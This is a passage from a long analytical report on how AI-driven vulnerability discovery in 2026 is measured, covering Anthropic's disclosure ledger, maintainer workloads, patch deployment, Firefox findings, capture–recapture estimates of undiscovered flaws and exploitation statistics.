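The 217 are ledger entries with the status "fixed". The dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629 over the same two months, an increase of 208 instead of 15. Garrity (2026) had already noticed in September that the two sources disagreed, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic should explain the difference, but 217 is probably too low, because VulnCheck has traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic and open-source projects usually publish an entry together with the fix.

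Even 629 may be an undercount. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to use Claude to search the project's code for the fix.

The number of duplicates in the ledger jumped from 2 to 1,670. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so VulnCheck also seems to misread the jump when it takes it as a sign that other people find and fix the flaws while Anthropic holds them back. The jump suggests that the 37,966 candidates include thousands of repeats, because more than a fifth of the ledger's entries were duplicates. Garrity's count of 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them is better evidence that other people find the same flaws. Those 18 were removed from the code but not added to Anthropic's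 total.

### When maintainers check the reports

Anthropic says 94.2% of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real. That figure includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because normal use of the program never reaches the faulty code.

Maintainers sometimes confirm a much smaller share of findings. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to maintainers without human review. Of 34 such reports that curl has published, the project decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and hadn't yet assessed the other nine. So only about a quarter of the assessed reports described a vulnerability. The 94.2% applies to findings that people had reviewed, so this result doesn't refute it, but it does show that the figure shouldn't be applied to the unreviewed candidates.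 New flaws may also be unusually hard to find in curl because so many people have searched it.

Maintainers also rated findings as less severe than Claude did. Of the findings both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity. If Claude also rated the 33,000 serious flaws in the October announcement, and overrated them to the same degree, about 18,500 would still count as serious.

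This checking can be a lot of work for a small project. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70. According to an account from the project in Infosecurity Magazine, it received a little over 400 reports in the past twelve months, of which 43 led to a published CVE entry. An engineer still had to read, understand and answer the rest. A false report can take longer to check than a true one, because it is often harder to show that something can't be exploited than to show that it can.

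The nine in ten reports that did not lead to an entry were not necessarily false. Several people may have reported the same flaw, which would get only one entry. Some reports probably described real bugs that had no effect on security. If the number of reports rose steeply during the year, many of the 400 are recent, and OpenSSL may not have finished reviewing them. The figure is a better measure of the work needed to get one entry, about nine reports, than of the reporters' accuracy.

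### Closing the bounty

Some projects have stopped paying for reports in response to the load. curl ended its bounty in January. Google stopped accepting submissions to its bounty for open-source software on 1 October 2026 and will reconsider in early 2027, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. Like curl, Google was receiving more and more invalid reports, many of them apparently from AI.

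Ending a bug bounty affects later vulnerability counts, whatever happens to the software. Suppose a project receives 100 reports a month, ten of which are real. It ends its bounty and then receives 20 a month, six of which are real. The number of confirmed flaws has fallen by 40%, and the share of reports that are real has tripled. Four real flaws a month now go unreported, but someone who didn't know about the bounty might conclude that the code had become safer and the reporters more accurate.

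Ending a bounty doesn't always lower the count, though. curl published 18 flaws in June, its largest batch ever, five months after it stopped paying for reports. AI tools have made searching so easy that some people and companies do it without a reward. We can't tell how many flaws curl would have published if it had kept the bounty, so analysts should treat January 2026, when the bounty ended, as a break in its series.

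Duplicate reports cause a similar problem. Linux creator Linus Torvalds complained that AI reports had made the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", partly because different people run the same tools and report the same bugs. The number of reports may then depend more on how many people use a tool than on how many flaws there are.

### From a fix to a release

In May, Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks on average to patch. At the time, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs it had reported. An average over those 75 leaves out the slow cases, because nobody knew yet how long they would take.

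Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. By November, some of its serious reports were past that deadline and still unpublished, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic is giving those maintainers another 30 days. For reports it sends from January 2027, the deadline will be 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, with exceptions for fixes that are hard to deploy.

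The shorter deadlines will make flaws public sooner, so the number of public flaws could jump in early 2027 even if Claude finds no more than before. The deadlines may also speed up repairs. If they don't, more flaws will become public before a fix exists, and attackers will learn of them while running systems still contain them.

Anthropic's 629 patches may not all have reached a release. The dashboard defines a patched flaw as one for which maintainers have "created and released" a fix, but its glossary only requires that a patch "has landed", which could mean a change in the development version that users don't have yet. When Malcolm looked up three flaws in February, two had been fixed only in the development version.

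Companies that own the code can fix flaws faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool for businesses, used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched in Anthropic's May figures. Anthropic attributes the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. If the code runs on the company's own servers, releasing a fix can also install it. The partners' 129,000 flaws may therefore not go unfixed for as long as the open-source ones.

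### Installing the patch

The most widely quoted data on this last step come from the yearly data breach report by Verizon, a telecoms company. The 2026 edition covers more than 13,000 organisations. According to CyberScoop, in 2025 these organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers already use these flaws, so organisations have more reason to fix them than most other flaws.

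The 43-day median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing, because with only 26% of all the flaws fixed, the median flaw would still be open and have no fixing time. If so, the typical delay across all the flaws is longer than 43 days.

"Fully" is a strict test, however. An organisation that patches 990 of its 1,000 affected machines still counts as not having fixed the flaw, so the 26% is not the share of machines with a patch.

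Security Point Break (2026) cites Verizon's figures for vulnerability "instances", which presumably count each flaw once for every machine that has it. Instances rose from 296 million to 527 million, while the number that organisations proactively fixed rose by about 30%, to 63.7 million. The share fixed therefore fell from about 17% to 12%. Some of the growth in instances could come from a larger or different sample.

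The likely cause of this decline is that organisations faced about 50% more of these critical flaws than the year before. An organisation that fixed 38% of 100 flaws would have fixed 38, and one that fixed 26% of 150 would have fixed 39. On these rough figures, organisations fixed about as many flaws as before, but the share fell because there were more to fix. If their capacity stays the same, every further increase in known exploited flaws will lower the share they fix. AI-driven discovery in 2026 can't explain the decline because, as CPO Magazine points out, Verizon's data run from November 2024 to October 2025.

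US federal agencies will be under pressure to patch faster, because a June 2026 government directive requires them to patch certain critical flaws within three days, according to Help Net Security's *Qualys CISO on what security teams can do as exploit campaigns grow*. In the same article, the security company Qualys says that it rolled out more than 150 million patches in the past year, 40 million of them automatically, and that customers reversed fewer than 0.1%. The low reversal rate is a good sign for automatic patching, since reversing a patch usually puts the flaw back. But without knowing how many machines still needed a patch, we can't tell whether exposure rose or fell.

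Nathan Smolenski of Qualys wants companies to track the "average window of exposure". The usual measure of repair time starts when someone discloses a flaw. His starts when the flaw becomes exploitable in the company's own systems, which can be much earlier, and ends when the company has checked that the flaw is closed. This is closer to what matters for security, but it can mislead while AI tools are finding old flaws. A company that finds and fixes a flaw from 2015 adds an eleven-year window to its average, which makes its score worse even though the fix made it safer.

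A scan of the internet could measure exposure more directly, by checking which version of a program each machine runs. It would miss machines behind a firewall. It would also count some patched machines as vulnerable, because Linux distributions often add a security fix to an old version of a program without changing the main version number.

### Machines that the fix never reaches

When a manufacturer stops supporting a router, the owner usually gets no more patches, and any remaining flaw stays until the owner throws the router away. If owners retire 15% of the remaining routers each year, 44% are still running after five years. AI tools can keep finding flaws in these routers, which adds to the number of known flaws but doesn't make a patch more likely.

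Abandoned software has the same problem. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Daniel Larson of CISA described AI tools finding flaws in abandoned projects where it was unclear who should assign the CVE entry, let alone write a fix.

A fix to a library takes more steps to reach running systems. One of Anthropic's best-known finds is a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, that would let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have fixed it, so it counts as one patched flaw, but billions of devices use wolfSSL. Many programs contain their own copy of a library, and they keep its flaws until their developers replace the copy, release an update and persuade people to install it. The old jQuery flaws in Black Duck's data show how long that can take.

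The total number of "patched" flaws would be the same whether most of the exposure to the wolfSSL flaw disappeared in the first few months or hardly any of it did.

### Removal that leaves no record

The records described so far overstate removal, but they also leave out many fixes, including those made before software reaches users. Some Glasswing partners scan new code before they put it into production, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and Ken Williams of the technology company Broadcom told the CVE forum that AI tools are finding flaws in pre-production code. Catching a flaw at this stage reduces the inflow to the stock of vulnerabilities in running systems but adds nothing to the outflow. Any of the 129,000 flaws that were in unreleased code should therefore not count as removed from running systems.

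Companies also fix their own internal software without telling anyone. At the forum, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One described a process in which AI writes fixes, people review them, and frequent releases deploy them quickly. About 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes. He added that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it. A bank that fixes every flaw would remove many harmless ones along with the dangerous ones, and none of these fixes would appear in the CVE catalogue.

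Deleting code removes flaws that nobody has found. If a project drops an old feature with 50,000 lines and one flaw per 10,000 lines, five flaws disappear, and the only trace is a commit that may not mention security. Researchers could estimate this outflow by multiplying the number of deleted lines by the density of flaws in similar code. The density is hard to estimate because developers may delete the old, neglected code where flaws are most common.

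A rewrite in a memory-safe language does the same on a larger scale. One example is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from Zig to Rust. Zig relies more on the programmer to use memory correctly than Rust does, so such a port can remove a whole class of flaws, including latent ones, without generating a CVE entry.

But every rewritten line is also new code, which can contain new flaws. Rust doesn't stop a programmer from forgetting to check a password, and it allows "unsafe" sections in which the compiler skips some of its checks. A port doesn't help people who keep running the old version. To measure the net effect, researchers would have to examine the last version before the port and the first one after it with equal effort. They would also have to count flaws of every type, because counting only memory flaws would make almost any port to Rust look like a success.

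### Flaws that arrive with the fix

A fix can fail or add a new flaw. If developers release 1,000 fixes, of which 50 don't work and 30 each add a new flaw, they have removed a net 920 flaws. The CVE catalogue can overstate this progress because a failed fix often gets a second entry when someone notices the failure, so the original flaw appears twice.

Patches also usually come in a release with other changes. People who updated from curl 8.20.0 to 8.21.0 got rid of the 18 flaws that the project published in June. But by mid-November, the newer version had only 13 fewer known flaws than the older one. The update had apparently introduced five new flaws, and that number may rise as people keep searching. The five may not have come from the security fixes, but users who install the release for those fixes get the other changes too.

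Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs* seems to suggest that AI agents make this problem far worse. It reports that 65–75% of the agents' "working patches" bring back vulnerabilities that people had already fixed. Checkmarx, which sells code security tools, commissioned the research from Ilya Kabanov, who runs the company The Weather Report. He tested four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on existing benchmarks.

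The figure comes from SusVibes, a benchmark of 200 tasks in large open-source projects. In each task, an agent has to build a feature that a programmer on the real project once built with a vulnerability, which someone later found and fixed. The benchmark tests whether the agent's version works and whether it has the same vulnerability. Nobody asks the agents to fix a vulnerability, and "patch" here just means a change to the code.

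The agents' code worked in 83–95% of the tasks, but was also secure in only 24–36% of them. Reminding the agent to follow good security practice raised the share of tasks with working, secure code by one to eight percentage points. Asking it to think through possible attacks before writing the code and then to review the result raised the share to 47–56%, but used about two and a half times as much computing.

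These results are poor, but they are weak evidence about ordinary patching. An agent repairing a known flaw has a report describing it and often a test for the repair, while an agent in SusVibes has to think of the danger itself. Checkmarx also acknowledges that the researchers chose tasks where the vulnerable version is the natural way to build the feature, and that the rate is probably lower for everyday code. The benchmark contains only features that human programmers got wrong, so the human failure rate on the same tasks is 100% by design. This doesn't show that the agents are better than people, because the benchmark leaves out all the features that people got right the first time and so provides no meaningful human rate to compare with the 65–75%.

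The results are more relevant to rewrites. An agent that rebuilds a program from a description of its intended behavior, without studying the old fixes, is in much the same position as an agent in the benchmark and could repeat mistakes that the original developers corrected years ago. An agent that translates existing code line by line works from code that already includes those fixes.

In Surikov's experiment, which was closer to patching, some repairs introduced new types of scanner alert. But the programs were short, and a new alert is not always a new vulnerability. Capital One's 80% figure doesn't settle the question either, because a reviewer who accepts a fix unchanged may have overlooked a flaw in it.

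A direct test would start with a random sample of released security fixes, some written by agents and some by people. Researchers would run the original attack and a few variations against each fixed version, then audit the changed lines for new flaws without knowing who wrote them. They would also need to compare fixes of similar difficulty, because agents would look more reliable than they are if teams gave them only the easy repairs.

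## How many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered?

Finding flaws makes software harder to attack in the long run only if it noticeably reduces the number left to find, an effect researchers call depletion. If depletion is under way, the surge of 2026 should eventually fade. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, defenders could publish 17,000 CVE entries a month for years and attackers would still find new flaws about as easily as before.

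### An old dispute

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* used data up to May 2003 to test whether researchers were depleting the supply of vulnerabilities. It studied individual releases, such as Windows NT 4.0, because a release contains a fixed set of flaws from the day it ships. If researchers were using up that set, they should have found fewer flaws as the release got older.

He counted the flaws that people found each quarter in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no statistically significant decline in any of them. He also grouped flaws from all the programs in his study by the year they first appeared in a release. Among the groups from 1997 to 2000, the number of flaws found clearly declined only for 1999. These tests could easily have missed a slow decline, since FreeBSD 4.0, for example, had only 39 known flaws.

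When Rescorla pooled all 1,391 flaws he could date, the rate of discovery did decline. The curve he fitted implies that people find half of all flaws within about 2.8 years, although the paper gives two and a half years in one place and three and a half in another. It also implies a total of 1,521 flaws, which would have left only about 130 to find in more than 30 programs, including Windows XP and the Linux kernel. Rescorla considered the pooled data biased towards showing depletion because many of the programs were only a few years old and couldn't yet have any old flaws.

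He concluded that finding and publishing flaws might not be worth the effort. Publishing a flaw helps attackers break into unpatched machines. That harm is justified if attackers would probably have found the same flaw themselves, but if the supply of flaws is endless, they would almost certainly have found a different one.

*RE*, Whelan's (2004) reply on a security mailing list, compares Rescorla's reasoning to that of a man on a leaking ship who stops bailing because the water level isn't falling. The comparison fits software in general, where new code keeps adding flaws, but it doesn't answer Rescorla, because a release whose code doesn't change gains no new flaws.

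In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment did find depletion in the operating system OpenBSD. He later added a note to the paper saying that the larger dataset in his study with Schechter showed the decline starting later and proceeding more slowly.

The two results may differ because the programs differ, but neither is conclusive because nobody recorded how hard people were searching. Rescorla admitted that his only measure of effort was the number of flaws found, which was also what he was trying to explain.

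### What Talos and Mozilla assume

Dontje (2026), writing for Cisco's security research group Talos in *There's only so much code*, argues for depletion. AI models are working through decades of old code in widely used products, and the number of new flaws found may level off and then decline, as it did after past spikes, which came when researchers learned of a new kind of bug. Rescorla had described the same pattern, in which people find a rash of the new bugs and then run out of easy ones, as a possible source of error in his data.

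Talos makes its forecast conditional on developers fixing the backlog in old code and building AI checks into how they write new code. The forecast also needs an assumption about flaws that today's models can't find. A new kind of bug stays the same while models keep improving, and each stronger model may find flaws that earlier ones missed.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and nobody adds new ones. The current model can find 300 of them, and each quarter it finds 40% of those 300 that it hasn't already found. After a year, a stronger model is released that can also find 400 of the others.

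| Quarter | Model | Flaws found | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current | 120 | 880 |
| 2 | Current | 72 | 808 |
| 3 | Current | 43 | 765 |
| 4 | Current | 26 | 739 |
| 5 | Stronger | 176 | 563 |

By the fourth quarter, almost 75% of the program's flaws remain, even though discoveries have fallen by 78%. An analyst who looked only at the drop in discoveries might wrongly conclude that the program was nearly clean.

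Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) is more confident than Talos, arguing that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all. Until now, an attacker could spend months looking for a single flaw that automated tools had missed. If a model can cheaply find every flaw that a human expert could, that search no longer gives the attacker an advantage. Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees, provided that developers write the patches and users get them quickly.

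Mozilla believes that future models won't uncover a large new supply of flaws, because it hasn't seen any that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. But it has only seen flaws that people or current models could find, which is little evidence about flaws that neither can find. Mozilla's better argument is that programmers build Firefox in separate parts so that people can understand it, which limits how obscure a flaw can be. In a footnote, it concedes that AI could undermine this by writing code that people no longer understand, in which case the difficulty of finding flaws might grow faster than the tools improve.

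| | Assumption about new flaws | Assumption about flaws that only stronger models can find |
|---|---|---|
| Talos | AI checks keep most of them out of releases | Too few to restart the surge |
| Mozilla | Defenders find them faster than programmers add them | Hardly any, as long as people can understand the code |
| Rescorla's case of no depletion | None, because a release is fixed | None, because the supply is already too large to dent |

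### Firefox, release by release

Firefox should be a good test, because Mozilla has said how many flaws particular models found. Mozilla fixed 22 flaws in Firefox 148 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and 271 in Firefox 150 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found.

The two numbers come from very different searches. For Firefox 148, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports over two weeks, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the system Mozilla then built, which runs many searches in parallel, each on one file, and has the model write a test case that triggers the suspected flaw. Mozilla first used this system with Opus 4.6, which also found many unknown flaws, and later switched to Mythos.

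The jump from 22 to 271 therefore reflects a new model, a new method and probably much more computing. A commenter on LWN's *Firefox* (2026), a news item about the announcement, similarly objected that nobody had run both models on the same code under the same conditions. Another replied that Firefox's developers were trying to improve their browser, not write a research paper. Both are right, but without such a comparison, we can't tell how much of the increase came from the model.

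A steady count of bug fixes can be misleading. Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025, using experienced staff, fuzzers and outside reports. In April 2026 it fixed 423. The newly found bugs included one that was 20 years old and another that was 15, so the steady count in 2025 reflected the limits of the search rather than a shortage of flaws.

Of the 423 flaws, 41 came from outside reports and 271 were the ones found with Mythos in Firefox 150. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third with Mythos, a third with other models and a third by other means, such as fuzzing.

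No comparable figures seem to exist for later releases:

| Release | Published count | Model and effort |
|---|---|---|
| 148 | 22 flaws found by AI | Opus 4.6; 112 reports in two weeks |
| 150 | 271 flaws found by AI | Early Mythos Preview in Mozilla's system; amount of computing not stated |
| Other April releases | About 37 flaws found by Mythos | Mythos Preview in Mozilla's system |
| 151 | 28 entries from outsiders, plus three that bundle Mozilla's own finds | Not stated |
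| 152 | 42 entries | Not stated |
| 153 to 160 | No count by model | Not stated |

The figure for Firefox 151 comes from an article on longform.social, and the one for Firefox 152 from Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2026). Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) mentions "hundreds" of flaws but doesn't give a count for each release.

The later numbers in this table count CVE entries, so the 271 and the 42 can't be compared directly. Mozilla groups many of the bugs it finds itself into a single entry. In Firefox 150, three such entries covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in total. The 42 entries for Firefox 152 could therefore represent a few dozen flaws or several hundred.

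The bundles may have changed too. Mozilla (2026) called the bundle in its Firefox 152 advisory "Memory safety bugs". For Firefox 155, Mozilla (2026) called it "Internally found bugs" and mentioned other security-relevant defects as well as memory corruption. If flaws that once had their own entries now go into a bundle, the number of entries will fall even if Mozilla fixes just as many flaws.

A researcher could probably count the bugs in each bundle, since Mozilla expected its readers to add up those in Firefox 150. But Mozilla has also sped up its releases. It took about 13 weeks to get from Firefox 150 to 153, or more than four weeks per release. It then took 16 weeks, or a little over two weeks per release, to reach Firefox 160, which stack.watch's *Mozilla Firefox Open source web browser* dates to 10 November. If flaws had been found at a constant rate, the number per release would have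 fallen by almost half.

The outside reports in Firefox 151 are a small sign that the browser still had vulnerabilities left to find. Four of the 28 were high-risk, including a possible escape from the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a website's code away from the rest of the computer. Right after Mozilla's largest search, outsiders had found serious flaws that Mozilla had either missed or not yet fixed. Mozilla's engineers wrote in May that they had not yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs.

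### Estimating the total from the overlap

Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, also works for vulnerabilities. The biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about 30% of all the fish.

Suppose one team finds 300 flaws in a program, and another team, working independently on the same version, finds 200. Both lists include 60 of the same flaws. The first team found 60 of the second team's 200 flaws, or 30%, so it probably found about 30% of all the flaws in the program. The estimated total is 300 ÷ 0.3 = 1,000. Together the teams found 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 560 undiscovered.

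If the teams have 60 flaws in common, the estimated total has a 95% range of roughly 800 to 1,200 from chance alone. The estimate is much less precise when the overlap is small. With only six flaws in common, it would be 10,000, with a range of about 4,600 to 27,000.

The larger danger is that both teams find the same easy flaws. Suppose a program has 200 easy flaws and 2,000 hard ones:

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
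|---|---|---|---|
| In the program | 200 | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| Found by the first team | 160 | 140 | 300 |
| Found by the second team | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Found by both | 96 | 6 | 102 |

The teams again find 300 and 200 flaws, but they now have 102 in common, so the estimated total is 300 × 200 ÷ 102, or about 590. Since the teams found 398 different flaws, they would conclude that about 190 remain. In fact, 1,802 remain, more than nine times as many.

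Estimating the two groups separately would remove most of the error, giving 200 easy flaws and about 1,900 hard ones. But nobody knows in advance which flaws are easy, so researchers would have to sort them by a substitute, such as the type of flaw or the part of the program it is in. The estimate would still omit hard flaws that neither team could ever find.

Other errors make the estimate too high. If one team searches the code that displays web pages and the other searches the code that handles network connections, they will find few of the same flaws, however many each finds. False alarms also raise the estimate, because two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. If 100 of the first team's 300 findings were false and the second team reported none of them, the estimate would be 1,000 when it should be about 670.

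The 22 and 271 flaws in Firefox can't go into this formula. Mozilla had already fixed the 22 in Firefox 148, so a later search of the updated code could not find them again. A fair test would run Mythos on an older version that still has the 22 flaws and count how many of them it finds.

### How often do searchers find the same flaws?

Rescorla's argument and capture–recapture both depend on how often separate searchers find the same flaw. In a mailing-list exchange about Rescorla's paper, Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that, in his experience, the bugs he found were closely related to the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla (2004) replied that this was an open question that hadn't been studied enough.

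If Simon was right, fixing a flaw is more useful than Rescorla thought, because an attacker would often have found the same flaw. But a high overlap of this kind doesn't mean that few flaws are left to find. In the example with easy and hard flaws, the first team also found just over half of the second team's flaws, yet more than 80% of all flaws were still undiscovered.

Records of AI searches from 2026 give very different impressions of how often separate searches find the same flaws. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's ledger lists thousands, so this small overlap would suggest that a huge number of vulnerabilities exist, but the many duplicates within the ledger would suggest far fewer.

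Neither figure is a good basis for an estimate. The 18 are a minimum, because other people may have found more of the flaws Anthropic found but not yet reported them, or maintainers may not yet have fixed them. The repeats come from similar models searching the same projects, and these models probably tend to find the same flaws. This also explains Torvalds's complaint that people with the same tools keep reporting the same Linux bugs. A thousand people running one model therefore find far fewer distinct flaws than a thousand independent searches would.

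A comparison between different companies' models would be more useful, but none from 2026 seems to be public. Firefox may offer a chance to make one. Mozilla (2026) credits flaws to Amy Burnett of OpenAI in its advisory for Firefox 154, but doesn't say whether an AI model found them. If OpenAI and Mozilla both searched the same version and kept full lists of what they found, including flaws the other had already reported, researchers could measure the overlap. The companies would have to make their lists before sharing any findings, because each has little reason to record a flaw it knows the other has listed.

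Even two companies' models may not be independent, because they are trained on much of the same public code and the same descriptions of past flaws, and could miss the same things. Human experts or a fuzzer would be a better second search, because they work differently. However, a fuzzer and a model may each be good at finding flaws that the other can hardly find, which would push the estimate too high. Comparing estimates from several pairs of searches would be safer than relying on one pair. If the estimate is 600 from two models but 3,000 from a model and a team of people, the two models are probably finding the same easy flaws.

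### Planted flaws and flaws found only once

Researchers can also measure how much a search misses by planting flaws themselves. Suppose they add 100 flaws to a copy of a program, and a model finds 40 of them along with 120 real ones. If the model also found 40% of the real flaws, the program had about 300 real flaws, and about 180 remain undiscovered.

This works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. If they are easier, the model might find 80 of the 100 planted flaws but only 20% of the real ones. The estimate from its 120 real finds would then be 150 real flaws in total, with 30 still undiscovered, when there are actually 600, with 480 undiscovered.

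One way to get realistic flaws is to undo old security fixes. Famous flaws are unsuitable because a model may know them from its training data. Recent Firefox flaws would be better candidates because Mozilla keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, although anyone can still read the changes to the code. But somebody has already found every flaw that has a fix. If undiscovered flaws are harder to find, the measured hit rate will still be too high.

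In another method, researchers run a single model many times on the same unchanged code. If almost every run finds flaws that no other run has found, many more probably remain. If the runs keep finding the same flaws, there are few left that this model can find.

Suppose that the runs produce 400 confirmed findings, which describe 230 different flaws:

| Times found | Flaws | Findings |
|---|---|---|
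| Once | 150 | 150 |
| Twice | 50 | 100 |
| Five times | 30 | 150 |
| Total | 230 | 400 |

A standard estimate of the chance that the next finding is new is the number of flaws found only once divided by the total number of findings, which gives 150 ÷ 400, or about 38%. A related formula estimates how many flaws the runs have missed by squaring the number found once and dividing by twice the number found twice, which gives 150² ÷ (2 × 50) = 225. This is a low estimate, so together with the 230 flaws already found, at least 455 seem to be within the model's reach.

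The main limitation is that the estimate covers only flaws the model is able to find. A flaw it cannot find never appears in any run, so it has no effect on the formula. Repeated runs can show that the model has little left to find, but not that the program has few flaws left.

The calculation also needs data that security teams have little reason to keep. Mozilla's system saves its engineers work by removing findings that match known bugs, but the estimate depends on those repeats. Recording how often each flaw was found, before merging the duplicates, would take very little effort.

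### What would show depletion?

The clearest test would be to search a release, fix only the flaws found, and then repeat the search. Researchers could have one version of Mythos search Firefox 150 with a set number of runs per file, then use the same model, instructions and number of runs after the fixes. They should count each flaw when the model finds it, because the date of a fix also depends on how busy the developers are.

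Suppose three such searches find 271, 160 and 95 flaws. Each number is about 41% lower than the one before, which suggests that each search finds 41% of the flaws still within the model's reach. By that estimate, about 660 were within reach at the start and about 135 are left after the third search. The estimate depends on the decline being too large to be chance. A fall from 271 to 160 is large enough, but a fall from 271 to 250 would not be. The researchers should also plant a fresh set of similar flaws before each search, to confirm that it still finds the same share of them.

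A decline like this would show only that the model was running out of flaws it could find. The next step would be to have a stronger model search the same patched copy, and then human experts who haven't seen the earlier results.

| Same model again | Stronger model | Human experts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds few new flaws | Finds many | Not needed | The first model reached its limit |
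| Finds few | Finds few | Find many | The models share a blind spot |
| Finds few | Finds few | Find few | The release is running out of flaws that anyone can find |

The last row would be good evidence that the release is running out of vulnerabilities, especially if the same pattern held for high-severity flaws counted separately. Rescorla found that severe flaws, if anything, ran out more slowly than others, so the total could fall while people kept finding severe flaws at a steady rate.

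Mozilla's logs could add evidence about failed searches for vulnerabilities. Its engineers saw the models try many times to escape Firefox's sandbox with a technique that outside researchers had used successfully in earlier years. The attempts failed because Mozilla had since changed Firefox's design to block the technique. A hundred serious attempts that fail are better evidence that an attack no longer works than a month without reports, which may only mean that nobody tried.

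A frozen copy has no new code, so the researchers would also have to search each new release and determine when each flaw they find was introduced. If nearly all of them entered the code after Firefox 150, few older flaws would remain, and further discoveries would mostly measure how quickly new ones are being added. Mozilla wrote in May that it planned to scan changes as programmers add them, the kind of check that Talos's forecast requires. If those checks work, the number of new flaws per release should fall too.

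Even if Firefox were running out of undiscovered vulnerabilities, other software might not be. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's repair effort in the spring of 2026, while many small projects have only one volunteer. A program that nobody has searched properly may still have most of its easy-to-find flaws.

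## Do attacks measure security better than counts?

A vulnerability harms someone only when an attacker uses it, so attacks may seem a better measure of security than counts of flaws. Records of attacks also avoid some of the problems with CVE data. If a CNA assigns CVE numbers to thousands of old advisories, the CVE count rises without any increase in attacks. A successful attack also shows that at least one flaw is exploitable in practice, though nobody can list every such flaw. The two measures can differ widely. According to Dontje, only three of the 975 advisories in Microsoft's September release covered flaws that attackers had exploited.

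### Three counts of exploited flaws

Google's threat researchers recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Published CVEs rose by 105% and additions to CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) by 37% in the first nine months of 2026, compared with the same months of 2025, according to *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026), a newsletter from Cisco's Talos group. VulnCheck's broader catalogue gained 884 flaws in 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) and 495 in the first half of 2026 (CyberScoop, *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*, 2026).

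| Record | Period in 2026 | Growth in exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Google | January–August | +67% (monthly average, compared with 2025) |
| CISA's KEV | January–September | +37% (compared with the same months of 2025) |
| VulnCheck's KEV | January–June | +12% (monthly average, compared with 2025) |

All three counts rose, but by very different amounts, partly because VulnCheck's figure stops in June and CISA leaves out flaws that have no clear remedy.

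Rosendahl points out that CISA's catalogue had already grown by 30% the year before, so 37% is hardly a break in the trend. The number of exploited flaws rose by over a third while their share of published flaws fell by a third, so the same data can support an alarming headline or a reassuring one. The falling share doesn't mean new flaws are safer, because publishing a backlog of minor flaws would lower it even if attackers behaved as before.

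### Zero-days and patched flaws

The Google Threat Intelligence Group defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public. It counted an average of eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month from January to August 2026. But August alone had 22, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Without August, the 2026 average would be about nine, which is close enough to eight that chance could explain the difference.

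The other exploited flaws are n-days, which attackers started using after the patch came out. These rose from about three a month to about seven, on Google's figures. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes the company as saying that rapid attacks on high-risk flaws drove the growth "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Google thinks attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the patch fixed. That fits the rise in n-days, but zero-days account for roughly two fifths of the total increase in exploited flaws.

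The number of exploited flaws that Google rates High Risk rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in eight months of 2026, or from about two a month to nine. All other exploited flaws stayed at just over eight a month, so the whole increase came from the High Risk group. A change in how Google's analysts rate flaws could explain part of this shift.

These numbers are all small. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports Google's warning that a vendor's disclosure schedule or one busy group of attackers can skew a monthly count.

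### Why one exploitation rate is six times another

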